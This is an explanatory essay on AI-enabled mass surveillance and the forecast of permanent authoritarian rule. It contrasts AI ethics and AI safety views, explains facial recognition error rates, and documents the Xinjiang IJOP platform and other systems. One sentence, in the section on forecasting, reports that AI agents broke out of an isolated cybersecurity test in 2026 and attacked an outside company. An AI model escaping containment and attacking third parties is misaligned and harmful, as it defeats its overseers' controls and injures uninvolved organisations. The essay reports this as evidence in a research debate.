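# Mass surveillance and authoritarian AI: documented harm and the forecast of permanent totalitarian rule

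## What is in dispute, and the terms used

AI-enabled surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to watch people. Software recognises faces in camera footage, follows vehicles and phones, sifts messages, and picks out individuals or neighbourhoods for police attention. Police forces and governments in many countries already run such systems. When a government uses them to weaken its opponents and hold on to power, writers often call this authoritarian AI. Two groups of researchers count these practices among the dangers of AI, for different reasons. AI ethics scholars study the harms AI systems do to people now, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest and surveillance. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause catastrophe, either because people lose control of it or because they misuse it.

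The disagreement between them reached a wide public in 2023. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The signatories called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". On 30 May a second group signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

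Several ethics scholars called these warnings hype. The March letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and the researchers who wrote the paper objected within days. In a reply published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), they wrote of "fearmongering and AI hype" and said that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the institute, described the May statement to PopSci as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In August Alex Hanna, the institute's director of research, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American. They listed the dangers they thought real, beginning with wrongful arrests, followed by "an expanding surveillance dragnet".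 In the Deccan Herald's reprint of the essay, they urged the public not to fall for a "science-fiction maneuver".

Yet some safety researchers also fear surveillance, which Hanna and Bender presented as the real danger, in contrast to the imagined one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction sentence. In the same year, he and his colleagues argued in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that AI surveillance, together with AI persuasion and autonomous weapons, could let a small group entrench its control over society, perhaps permanently.

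The May sentence concerns extinction, and so does the reply by Hanna and Bender. Permanent tyranny is a different forecast, in which humanity survives, so a reader can reject the extinction warning without taking a position on permanent tyranny. The warning's organisers also acknowledged present harms, writing in their press release that it was crucial to address the damage AI was already doing. The *Stochastic Parrots* response to the March letter listed the concentration of power in a few hands among the harms the letter had ignored. The remaining dispute is over how far existing surveillance supports the forecast of permanent tyranny.

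### The two research communities

AI ethics and AI safety researchers publish in different places and start from different evidence. Ethics research draws on the social sciences and critical theory and appears mainly at two conferences founded in 2018, one on fairness, accountability and transparency and the other on AI, ethics and society. Safety research grew out of philosophical work on existential risk by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and much of it appears as preprints and blog posts from specialised laboratories.

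Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. They found that ethics papers deal mostly with injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. "Facial recognition" is among the terms that occur almost only in the ethics papers. This suggests that few safety researchers study the surveillance systems now in use, but it is weak evidence about what they believe, because the comparison used only titles and abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. A language model did the classifying, and its scores at first agreed only moderately with the researchers' own, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the finding that a large majority were disengaged.

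Co-authorship follows a similar pattern. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. This separation helps to explain why the two literatures on surveillance rarely engage with each other, but it has no bearing on which of them is right. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which included participants from both fields, said that the fields' goals were aligned and only their methods differed.

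### Mass surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing

Mass surveillance means monitoring a whole population or group without individual suspicion. A network of cameras that records the number plate of every passing car is mass surveillance, whereas a wiretap on one suspect's telephone is targeted surveillance. Cameras produce more footage than officers can watch, and AI removes much of that limit. According to *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, an introductory text on AI safety, software can search a city's calls and camera footage quickly and cheaply to build a profile of one person. Stored recordings also let an agency inspect what someone did years before becoming a person of interest, whereas a traditional spy could gather information only after that point.

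Facial recognition is software that compares images of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. The software first finds a face in an image and converts it into a template, a numerical encoding of the face. It then compares two templates and produces a similarity score, often a number between 0 and 1. The score means little by itself. As the vendor ROC's *Face Recognition Dictionary* (2018) explains, scores follow a different distribution in every vendor's product, so 0.8 from one program may be weaker evidence than 0.6 from another. The operator therefore sets a threshold, T, and the software reports a match when the score, s, is at least as high:

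s ≥ T

Wherever the operator sets the threshold T, some errors remain, because some pairs of photographs of the same person score lower than some pairs of strangers. Aware's *Comparison Scores*, another vendor's documentation, gives the example of a person who has aged or grown facial hair since the photograph on file, and whose score is so low that the software misses the match. Two strangers who look alike can score above the threshold. In a search for a suspect, flagging a stranger is a false positive and missing the suspect is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives.

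The software can compare faces in two ways. One-to-one matching checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. One-to-many matching is used to identify an unknown person, as when police compare a face from a shop camera with every picture in a database. NIST, the US standards agency that tests these algorithms, gives passports as an example of the first and criminal identification as an example of the second.

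Searching a larger database produces more false matches. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. An impostor at a passport gate is compared with one photograph, and so has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. A search through ten million licence photographs makes ten million comparisons and returns ten innocent people on average, whether or not the culprit is in the database.

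Police often search without a threshold. NIST (2019) distinguishes identification, with T above zero, from investigation, with T at zero, where the software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, however low their scores, for a person to examine. If the culprit is not in the database, every face on the list is someone else's. NIST found that even when the right person ranks first, the scores for at least 5% of images are often too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a human has to judge. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in facial recognition, spoke in WHYY's *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation* about Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, whom US police falsely arrested after the software misidentified them.

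Predictive policing is software that uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. A place-based program might use several years of burglary reports to identify the streets that officers should patrol tonight. In the 2010s, the Chicago police used a list that scored individuals by their estimated risk of being involved in a shooting.

### Authoritarian rule, totalitarian rule and lock-in

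Authoritarian rule limits political competition and accountability. Nursultan Nazarbayev, for example, held elections in Kazakhstan for nearly three decades and never faced a rival with a real chance of winning. Totalitarian rule also demands that the whole population submit to the state, in private life as well as in politics. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia in this way for four years and killed about a quarter of its people. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the V-Dem institute, which measures democracy, classes about half of the world's countries as autocracies. Very few of those are totalitarian. Evidence that a technology helps an ordinary autocrat win elections or break up protests therefore doesn't show that it helps anyone achieve total control.

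Lock-in has a weaker and a stronger meaning. Scholars of technology use the word for the processes that make an established choice difficult to reverse, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains. A police force that cannot get out of a ten-year camera contract has this kind of lock-in problem. Writers on the far future use the word for a regime, or its values, becoming extremely hard to change for a very long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a government that could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that the workforce's loyalty never faded. Stable totalitarianism is totalitarian rule that lasts in this way for many centuries, millennia or indefinitely.

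### Four claims about surveillance

Discussions of AI surveillance often run four claims together:

1. The harm claim: a surveillance system has injured identifiable people.
2. The spread claim: such injuries will reach more places and people, or follow from new uses.
3. The strengthening claim: surveillance will help a regime to stay in power.
4. The permanence claim: surveillance, with other uses of AI, will help to make a regime permanent.

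The claim that surveillance has caused harm is about the past, so a court record or police file can settle it, and one case is enough to prove it. The arrest of Robert Williams shows that facial recognition has led to a wrongful arrest, but not how often that happens.

The spread claim is the first to involve extrapolation, which means extending an observed case to new places, a larger scale, later times or more capable technology. Buolamwini extrapolated in The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), when she warned that the US Transportation Security Administration's plan to check travellers' identity by face scan at more than 400 airports would create infrastructure for surveillance. She is partly worried about function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than its original one. An agency that installs cameras to compare travellers with their own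 documents could later use them to search crowds for wanted people. The relevant evidence is in budgets, contracts and laws, and a legislature can stop the spread.

The strengthening claim is about political effects, so injuries do not establish it. Detroit's police gained no political control over anyone by arresting the wrong man. The two claims are even in some tension, since a wrongful arrest happens when the software fails, while a ruler who wants to find the organisers of a protest before it begins needs software that works. A ruler who mainly wants people to be afraid, though, may not mind the errors. To support the strengthening claim, one has to compare the regime with what would have become of it without the technology, and the technology could also weaken the regime. The EA Forum's *Totalitarianism*, a reference page written by members of the effective altruism movement, says that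 AI might destabilise totalitarian systems as well as entrench them.

The permanence claim requires far more. Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, says a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate at least a substantial part of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. He put the chance below 1%, using what he called a highly simplified calculation, but thought the subject still deserved attention because so many people might live under such a regime with little hope of escape. Surveillance would mainly help a regime entrench itself, chiefly by suppressing resistance from within. Foreign armies and the deaths of leaders have also ended such regimes, and domestic surveillance does little to prevent either.

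## Why AI ethics scholars count surveillance as a real risk

AI ethics scholars defend the claim that surveillance has done documented harm, and some want policymakers to concentrate on that harm. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the case most bluntly in an essay that Scientific American printed in February 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They asked policymakers to rely on independent, peer-reviewed research, including social science, into injuries such as the heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families, rather than on what they called junk science from corporate laboratories. For example, OpenAI had claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, and Hanna and Bender replied that nobody could test this while the company refused to share or even describe the data.

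Joy Buolamwini argued in October 2023 that calling hypothetical existential harms more important than existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

Four AI researchers at McGill University, the Université de Montréal and Google made the fullest version of the argument, though none of them is an ethics scholar in the sense used here. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that fear of a rogue superintelligence could draw regulators away from "more pressing risks", and they listed mass surveillance first. They meant an AI that is better than people at almost any mental task and has escaped human control. They called extinction by such a system possible but extremely unlikely.

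### The argument, premise by premise

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but their reasons come down to four premises:

1. Victims: we can name people whom surveillance has injured.
2. Mechanism: researchers have observed how the injury happens.
3. Accountability: identifiable people operate the systems, and courts or voters can hold them to account.
4. Remedies: we already know measures that reduce the harm.

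From these they conclude that surveillance should come before rogue superintelligence on a regulator's agenda.

Surveillance already has victims, including Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff. The known cases understate the harm, because police files don't record the people who stay away from a protest for fear of the cameras. Rogue superintelligence has had no victims so far, but that is poor evidence about whether it could happen. Richards and colleagues accept this when they call a large asteroid strike a known existential risk, although none has happened in human history. They rank asteroids low because a strike is improbable, so probability matters more to their argument than the absence of victims.

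The argument that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction depends on how it would happen. With facial recognition, anyone can follow the steps from a false match to a wrongful arrest. Richards and colleagues looked for comparable steps towards extinction. One species wipes out another, they wrote, by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. AI does none of these on its own today, since people supply its electricity and chips, control the weapons, and decide how many data centres to build. Before an AI could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Richards and colleagues call each of these steps a checkpoint at which people could see the danger coming and intervene.

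The checkpoints are a good reason to doubt that a machine acting alone would suddenly cause extinction, provided that people do intervene. They are much less reassuring when a government wants the outcome, because a ruler who automates policing to depend on fewer officers passes the checkpoints on purpose. There is also now some evidence of AI systems escaping control, though nobody has seen a superintelligence do so. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face.

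Accountability distinguishes surveillance from superintelligence less clearly than the argument requires. Someone wrongfully arrested in Detroit can sue, and a city council can cancel a contract. In Moscow neither route offers much hope, because Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and the intelligence services from its restrictions. The premise that people can be held accountable for surveillance is therefore strongest in democracies and weakest under the governments most likely to use surveillance against their opponents. Nobody could hold anyone to account after a superintelligence caused human extinction, but the companies trying to build one have executives and regulators today.

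Remedies for surveillance exist, though the ones that Richards and colleagues cite, the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and a set of World Economic Forum recommendations, are calls to action without legal force. Measures against rogue AI can only be preventive, such as their proposal to keep autonomous systems out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. A city can limit camera data and see whether abuses fall, but no one can test a safeguard that way if the event it guards against must never happen.

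### How much forecasting the argument allows

Richards and colleagues want to prevent the suffering that is possible with "existing and soon-to-exist technologies", so their position already includes a forecast. They say researchers should forecast near-term AI developments and discuss the potential harms. They object to long-range forecasts because, in their view, the unknowns grow exponentially as a forecast reaches further ahead.

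Other critics also make forecasts. Buolamwini's warning about face scans at airports concerned surveillance the government had yet to build. McQuillan (2023), a lecturer at Goldsmiths, argued in *Predicted benefits, proven harms* that the harms of AI "have been empirically demonstrated" while its benefits remain speculative. In the same essay, he made a bolder forecast than Buolamwini's, that Silicon Valley and far-right politics would converge and produce a new apparatus of control.

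The disagreement is therefore over how far ahead a forecast can reasonably reach and on what evidence. Richards and colleagues' test gives different results for different dangers. They count the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments among "existing risks, not hypothetical ones". The forecast of permanent totalitarian rule extends that risk over centuries, and by their own reasoning the unknowns should overwhelm it. Rogue AI is harder to dismiss as distant than it was in 2023. In September 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). This is one expert's judgement, but if he is right, the objection that the danger is too distant no longer applies to rogue AI.

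### Six systems in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, June 2026) gives the ethics scholars' position its broadest support so far. It traces six AI systems from conception to present use and examines which features of each aid authoritarian practices. Sania works at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Ziosi and Barez work at Oxford. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative partly supported the work, so concern about surveillance in use today also has backing from people who fund research on catastrophe.

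They chose systems from a range of political regimes, each with credible evidence that it used machine learning or similar statistical methods and with enough public information in English. For each system, they collected material on the same ten stages: the idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. Their sources included technical audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots, tribunal testimony and investigative journalism, and they examined most of them in July and August 2025.

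They then looked in each system for features that advance any of six authoritarian practices, which they had drawn from the political science literature:

- Coercive capacity is the extent to which the executive monopolises force and other kinds of compulsion.
- Accountability erosion means removing or weakening oversight.
- Symbolic safeguards are oversight procedures that exist on paper without real enforcement.
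- Information control covers monopolising or manipulating channels of information, and invasive monitoring.
- Anticipatory repression means coercing or intimidating people in advance, before they have done anything.
- Boundary control means drawing social or political categories that shut people out of their rights, minorities above all.

The table sets out which practices they linked to each system.

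| System | Country and use | Practices it advances | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, number-plate recognition | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, police searches for suspects | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, detection of welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Boundary control | Dismantled |
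| Lavender | Israel, selection of military targets in Gaza | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards, boundary control | Reportedly out of use, unconfirmed |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China, policing in Xinjiang | Coercive capacity, information control, anticipatory repression, boundary control | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia, face payment and police identification in the Moscow metro | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, information control, anticipatory repression | Expanding |

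Lavender is the deadliest of the six. An Israeli military intelligence unit built it to identify suspected militants, and Sania and colleagues report that it had an error margin of 10%. According to the press investigations they cite, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was male. The Israeli military says its analysts verify every target against international law. Sania and colleagues consider this safeguard symbolic because the rules still required it but analysts bypassed it. Lavender was used in war rather than to govern citizens, so it is far more relevant to the claim of harm than to whether a regime can hold on to power.

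SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six that the authorities have formally dismantled. Amsterdam developed it in-house to flag welfare applications that might be fraudulent, but in testing the developers found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than citizens. After bias audits, city officials ended the project, citing evaluation data that showed the software did worse than the system it was meant to improve on. The case met all the conditions of the ethics scholars' argument, with identifiable victims, a measurable error, officials who answered for the decision and a remedy that worked, but the authorities in Xinjiang and Moscow have allowed nothing similar.

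Sania and colleagues found the same kinds of enabling feature in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations, where they had expected sharp differences. These features were pooled data, civil records that officials turned over to policing, gaps in regulation, and staff who ignored the rules. Centralised systems escape oversight because few people outside the executive can veto them. Flock's network escapes it because the company, the police and the neighbourhoods that buy the cameras share responsibility and nobody clearly holds it.

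Part of the overlap follows from how they define authoritarianism, as a set of practices that any government may adopt. Political scientists mostly use the word for a type of regime, so finding such practices in Britain does not show that Britain is becoming an autocracy. In *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Bernard (2026) noticed a pattern that the emphasis on overlap tends to hide. Information control and anticipatory repression appeared only in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones. Six cases are too few to establish either the overlap or the pattern.

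Sania and colleagues call authoritarian uses of AI a current risk because the harm they documented did not depend on advanced models. The Xinjiang platform, for instance, gathers data with sophisticated computer vision but selects people for detention by simple rules. The damage came from decisions about whom to watch, which databases to connect and whether anyone would check the results. The researchers therefore object to treating the danger as dependent on progress in frontier models, the most capable systems available. They note that it can occur without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. This supports Hanna and Bender's argument about surveillance, which does not depend on how capable the software is, although their comparison of chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls fits the AI agents of 2026 badly.

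Sania and colleagues did not compare a weaker AI system with a stronger one in the same place, so they cannot say whether more capable AI would make repression cheaper, more widespread or harder to resist. Safety researchers' forecast is about these effects.

The authors also acknowledge that their six cases do not generalise to other uses of AI, and that the systems vary so much in scale and purpose that only broad features are comparable. They looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain them for later work, so the study cannot show how often surveillance systems are harmless. For every system except SlimmeCheck, they found little about the models or training data, and they learned more about the technology behind the Xinjiang platform than about Flock's. Hanna and Bender's complaint about trade secrecy at OpenAI therefore applies to surveillance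 vendors too, although an arrest or detention can become public even when the software stays secret.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Critics often add that warnings about distant catastrophe do damage by drawing attention away from present harms. McQuillan wrote that the focus on existential risk "sucks attention from everyday harms". Richards and colleagues explained that this could happen because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics have limited time, funders must choose what to support, and people take cues from one another about what matters. They also wrote that policies meant to reduce existential risk could conflict with those addressing present harms. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might make sense as protection against a rogue system but hinder transparency and protect monopolies. They thought work on present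 harms would not impair work on existential risk in the same way.

Yet much of this depends on claims about cause and effect that critics have mostly asserted without measuring. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, disputes one version of the argument, that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment and so distracts from real harm. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's release could have caused both the investment and the alarm. Even if the talk did increase investment, the analysis argues, it would not follow that anyone neglected current harms. But it concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harm.

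The best experimental evidence concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom, with more than 10,000 participants according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative in Zurich. They presented AI's risks in different ways and then measured participants' concerns. Warnings of catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms.

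This is strong evidence against the idea that an individual who hears about extinction stops caring about discrimination or misinformation. It does not settle the claim about institutions that Buolamwini and the Noema authors mainly make. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, while a legislative committee with limited time has to choose between them. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, calls the question contested because the experiments leave open how risk narratives affect agenda-setting, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

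Government actions in 2023 are mixed evidence on whether warnings of extinction drew attention away from other AI harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and lost jobs as well as security, and Buolamwini welcomed it as quite comprehensive. A few days later, the British government held an AI Safety Summit where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. The organisers replied that existing national and international processes were better suited to problems such as bias. Neither event shows what governments would have done without warnings of extinction.

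Some researchers deny that concern about present harms competes with concern about existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing systems can aggravate other existential risks, so work on present harms also addresses catastrophe. The position paper proposes mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they are. Campaigners also have a practical reason to link the two concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation, while messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern. Two of them work for a campaigning foundation, which may have a stake in the result. If they are right, extinction warnings may be too weak to draw much public concern away from present harms.

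The claim that distant AI risks distract from present harms is also weaker when the distant risk is permanent tyranny rather than extinction. A legislator who fears a permanent surveillance state and one who fears wrongful arrests would both want limits on how long police keep footage and which agencies may search it. The conflict that Richards and colleagues describe is strongest where the remedies differ, as with the open release of models.

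### How AI researchers rate the danger

Many AI researchers share ethics scholars' worry about authoritarian rulers. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal how much concern various developments over the next thirty years deserved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that, of the 1,345 who rated the use of AI by authoritarian rulers to control their populations, 73% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

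AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), between 69% and 72% expressed substantial or extreme concern about each of three dangers: authoritarian regimes controlling their populations, dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and growing inequality. The share concerned about authoritarian control has barely changed since 2023. Only false information (83%) and the manipulation of public opinion (77%) worried more researchers. A powerful AI with badly set goals worried 46%.

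A person can be extremely concerned about something unlikely, so these ratings don't mean that most AI researchers expect authoritarian control to succeed. Many do take catastrophe seriously, since 51% in the same round put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. The sample has weaknesses. About one in ten of those invited replied, which left 1,580 usable responses, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, according to the survey report. People who build AI also have no special knowledge of how dictatorships survive, so their answers are better evidence of how common the worry is than of whether it is correct.

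How AI risks rank depends on the survey question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% were most worried about an existential threat, compared with 11% for malicious use and 10% for misuse, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The researchers had to name their main worry, whereas AI Impacts let respondents rate every danger highly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, 23.5% put the centralisation of power among their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Centralisation of power is a broader category than surveillance by authoritarian rulers.

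## What has been documented in China

The fullest record of a government using AI against its own people comes from Xinjiang, a region of north-west China that is home to most of the country's nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), riots there in 2009 killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities from 2013. The government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in 2014, and in 2017 it started to intern Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. The camps, which it calls vocational training centres, are large enough to hold a million people or more.

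Officials choose whom to investigate partly through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a computer system built by the state-owned military contractor CETC. It gathers data on residents and sends officers the names of people it marks as suspicious. Much of what outsiders know about how it works comes from Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app that officers use to receive orders from the platform and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. The code is strong evidence of what the authorities wanted officers to record and do. But the researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers, so they learned little about the central system that produces the flags, which they called "largely a black box".

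### What the Xinjiang platform gathers

Machines collect some of the platform's data. Cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision, monitor streets and checkpoints, and devices called wifi sniffers pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints, gates called data doors read the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge. The platform also draws on records of electricity use, parcel deliveries and visits to petrol stations.

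Officials collect the rest in person. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials to visit families at home, and the app prompts them to enter details such as height, blood type, political affiliation and the colour of the family car. They also record whether the person uses any of 51 internet tools that the authorities consider suspicious, including WhatsApp. The platform files everything under the person's national identity number.

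### How the platform flags someone

The tests for suspicion are crude by comparison. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seems to work by "if a, then b" rules. When a driver stops for petrol, for instance, a camera reads the number plate and the driver has to swipe an identity card before filling up. If the driver is not the registered owner, the platform alerts an officer, who must find out why and decide whether it is suspicious.

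Other rules flag a household that uses more electricity than normal, a phone that has dropped off the network, or a person who has stayed abroad "for too long", although no Chinese law sets a limit. The app also instructs officers to investigate the relatives of people who have taken out a new phone number.

The officer receives the alert as an "investigative mission". In the case of the electricity bill, the mission shows the meter reading and the dates, and the officer picks an explanation from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The officer then decides whether the police should look further. For checkpoints, the code lists three actions to take when the platform recognises someone's card, phone or face: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

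Some people learn that they are on a list only when an alarm sounds. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim was released after several weeks in police detention, and for a week he could go anywhere. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and the police advised him to stay away from public places. In this way the authorities can confine some residents to their homes or districts while others keep making the trips to work that the economy needs.

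Experts disagree about how sophisticated the platform's flagging is. James Mulvenon, who works for a contractor to several US government agencies and helped ICIJ authenticate leaked documents, described the platform as a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgement. Human Rights Watch thought it might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed, and could not tell how far the central system used big-data algorithms. Human Rights Watch's view has better evidence because it is based on working code, but that code dates from November 2017 and covers only the app.

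Police in Urumqi, the regional capital, forced residents to install an app called Jingwang Weishi, which compares the files on a phone with a list of about 50,000 files that the police class as "violent and terrorist". The app compares hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files. Identical files produce identical hashes, so the app doesn't need to interpret a picture or recording. A Quran reading on the list triggers an alert, but an unlisted bomb-making video would not.

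Human Rights Watch (2023) found the results in a police database leaked to the Intercept, an American news site. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones and found listed files on about 1,400, or roughly one phone in 860. Common religious material made up 57% of the matching files but appeared on only 12% of the flagged phones. Nearly 42% of the flagged phones held something violent or gruesome, and 48% held files that Human Rights Watch could not identify. (A phone could fall into several groups.) The violent material included beheadings by Mexican drug cartels, and possessing a video is poor evidence of planning an attack. Files calling for violence turned up on 4% of the flagged phones. The database is very probably genuine, since two earlier investigations had extracted matching lists of hashes from two police apps.

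Officials also gave use of Zapya, a file-sharing app, as a reason for interning people, and this test covered far more people. In June 2017 Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, reported that 1,869,100 Uyghurs in the region had used the app in about a year, according to *China Cables*, an Irish Times article on a set of leaked bulletins. He noted that 32 of them, or about one in 58,000, had joined terrorist organisations.

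### From a flag to a camp

That reason appears in the Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture, which Human Rights Watch (2020) obtained through Radio Free Asia, a US government-funded broadcaster. The platform had apparently flagged each of them. Officials then weighed the flag with other information, including the person's "general performance", and decided whether to detain them. Prosecutors and judges seem to have had no part in these decisions, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve every arrest.

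The entry for a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T gives "links to sensitive countries" as the reason she was listed. It records four calls she received from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length to the second. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, her sister answered. One man was listed for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people on the list but accused none of that group of committing or plotting violence. About four in five of them were there because of a connection with someone else.

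Relatives abroad recognised 18 of the names, and two specialists on Xinjiang judged the document authentic. But it covers only people whom officials detained, so it cannot show how many of those flagged went free. One of Zhu's bulletins reports outcomes for one week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, and police detained another 706 on criminal grounds. Officials placed 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were temporarily unable to detain 5,508. They could not find some of the people flagged, and some had died but other people were still using their identity cards. The four figures add up to 23,993, which leaves 419 people unaccounted for.

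Excluding people whom officials could not detain, 89% of those with a recorded outcome were sent to a camp or jailed. Officials reviewed the flags but seldom overruled them. The high rate does not show that the flags were accurate, because the leaked orders told officials to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". But Mulvenon found that they matched the official templates for classified documents in every respect, and the bulletins describe the same platform that Human Rights Watch had found in the app and in procurement records.

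Human review later failed in the opposite direction, according to an official who had worked with the platform and spoke to Human Rights Watch in 2019. Until mid-2018, the official said, officers had to meet quotas, so they arrested drunkards and people who had argued in the street and accused them of extremism. After that, officers had too many alerts to check, so they asked leading questions ("you were working the fields?"), filled in the form and rarely marked anyone as suspicious. The app logs officers' locations and scores their performance, but by this account the monitoring did not make them do the work properly. If this one person's testimony is right, the number of people the platform helped to imprison depended heavily on what superiors demanded and what tired officers were willing to do.

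About 23,000 people in Konasheher county, Xinjiang, more than 12% of its adults, were in some form of internment in 2018, according to ICIJ's report on research by Adrian Zenz. The figure is not an estimate for the whole region. Zenz, a researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, analysed files taken from Xinjiang police networks, including thousands of photographs of detainees. His employer is an anti-communist organisation, but his paper passed peer review and he shared the files with 14 news organisations. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that a push notification from the platform had "recommended" the detention of Rahile Omer, a 14-year-old girl. The platform had flagged her as a "Type 12 person", meaning she had some connection with an existing police case.

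The authorities soon found other uses for the data. Government reports describe officials consulting the platform to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, pick model Party members, and, in Turpan County, choose politically reliable people to transfer to factories elsewhere in China.

### Health codes in Henan

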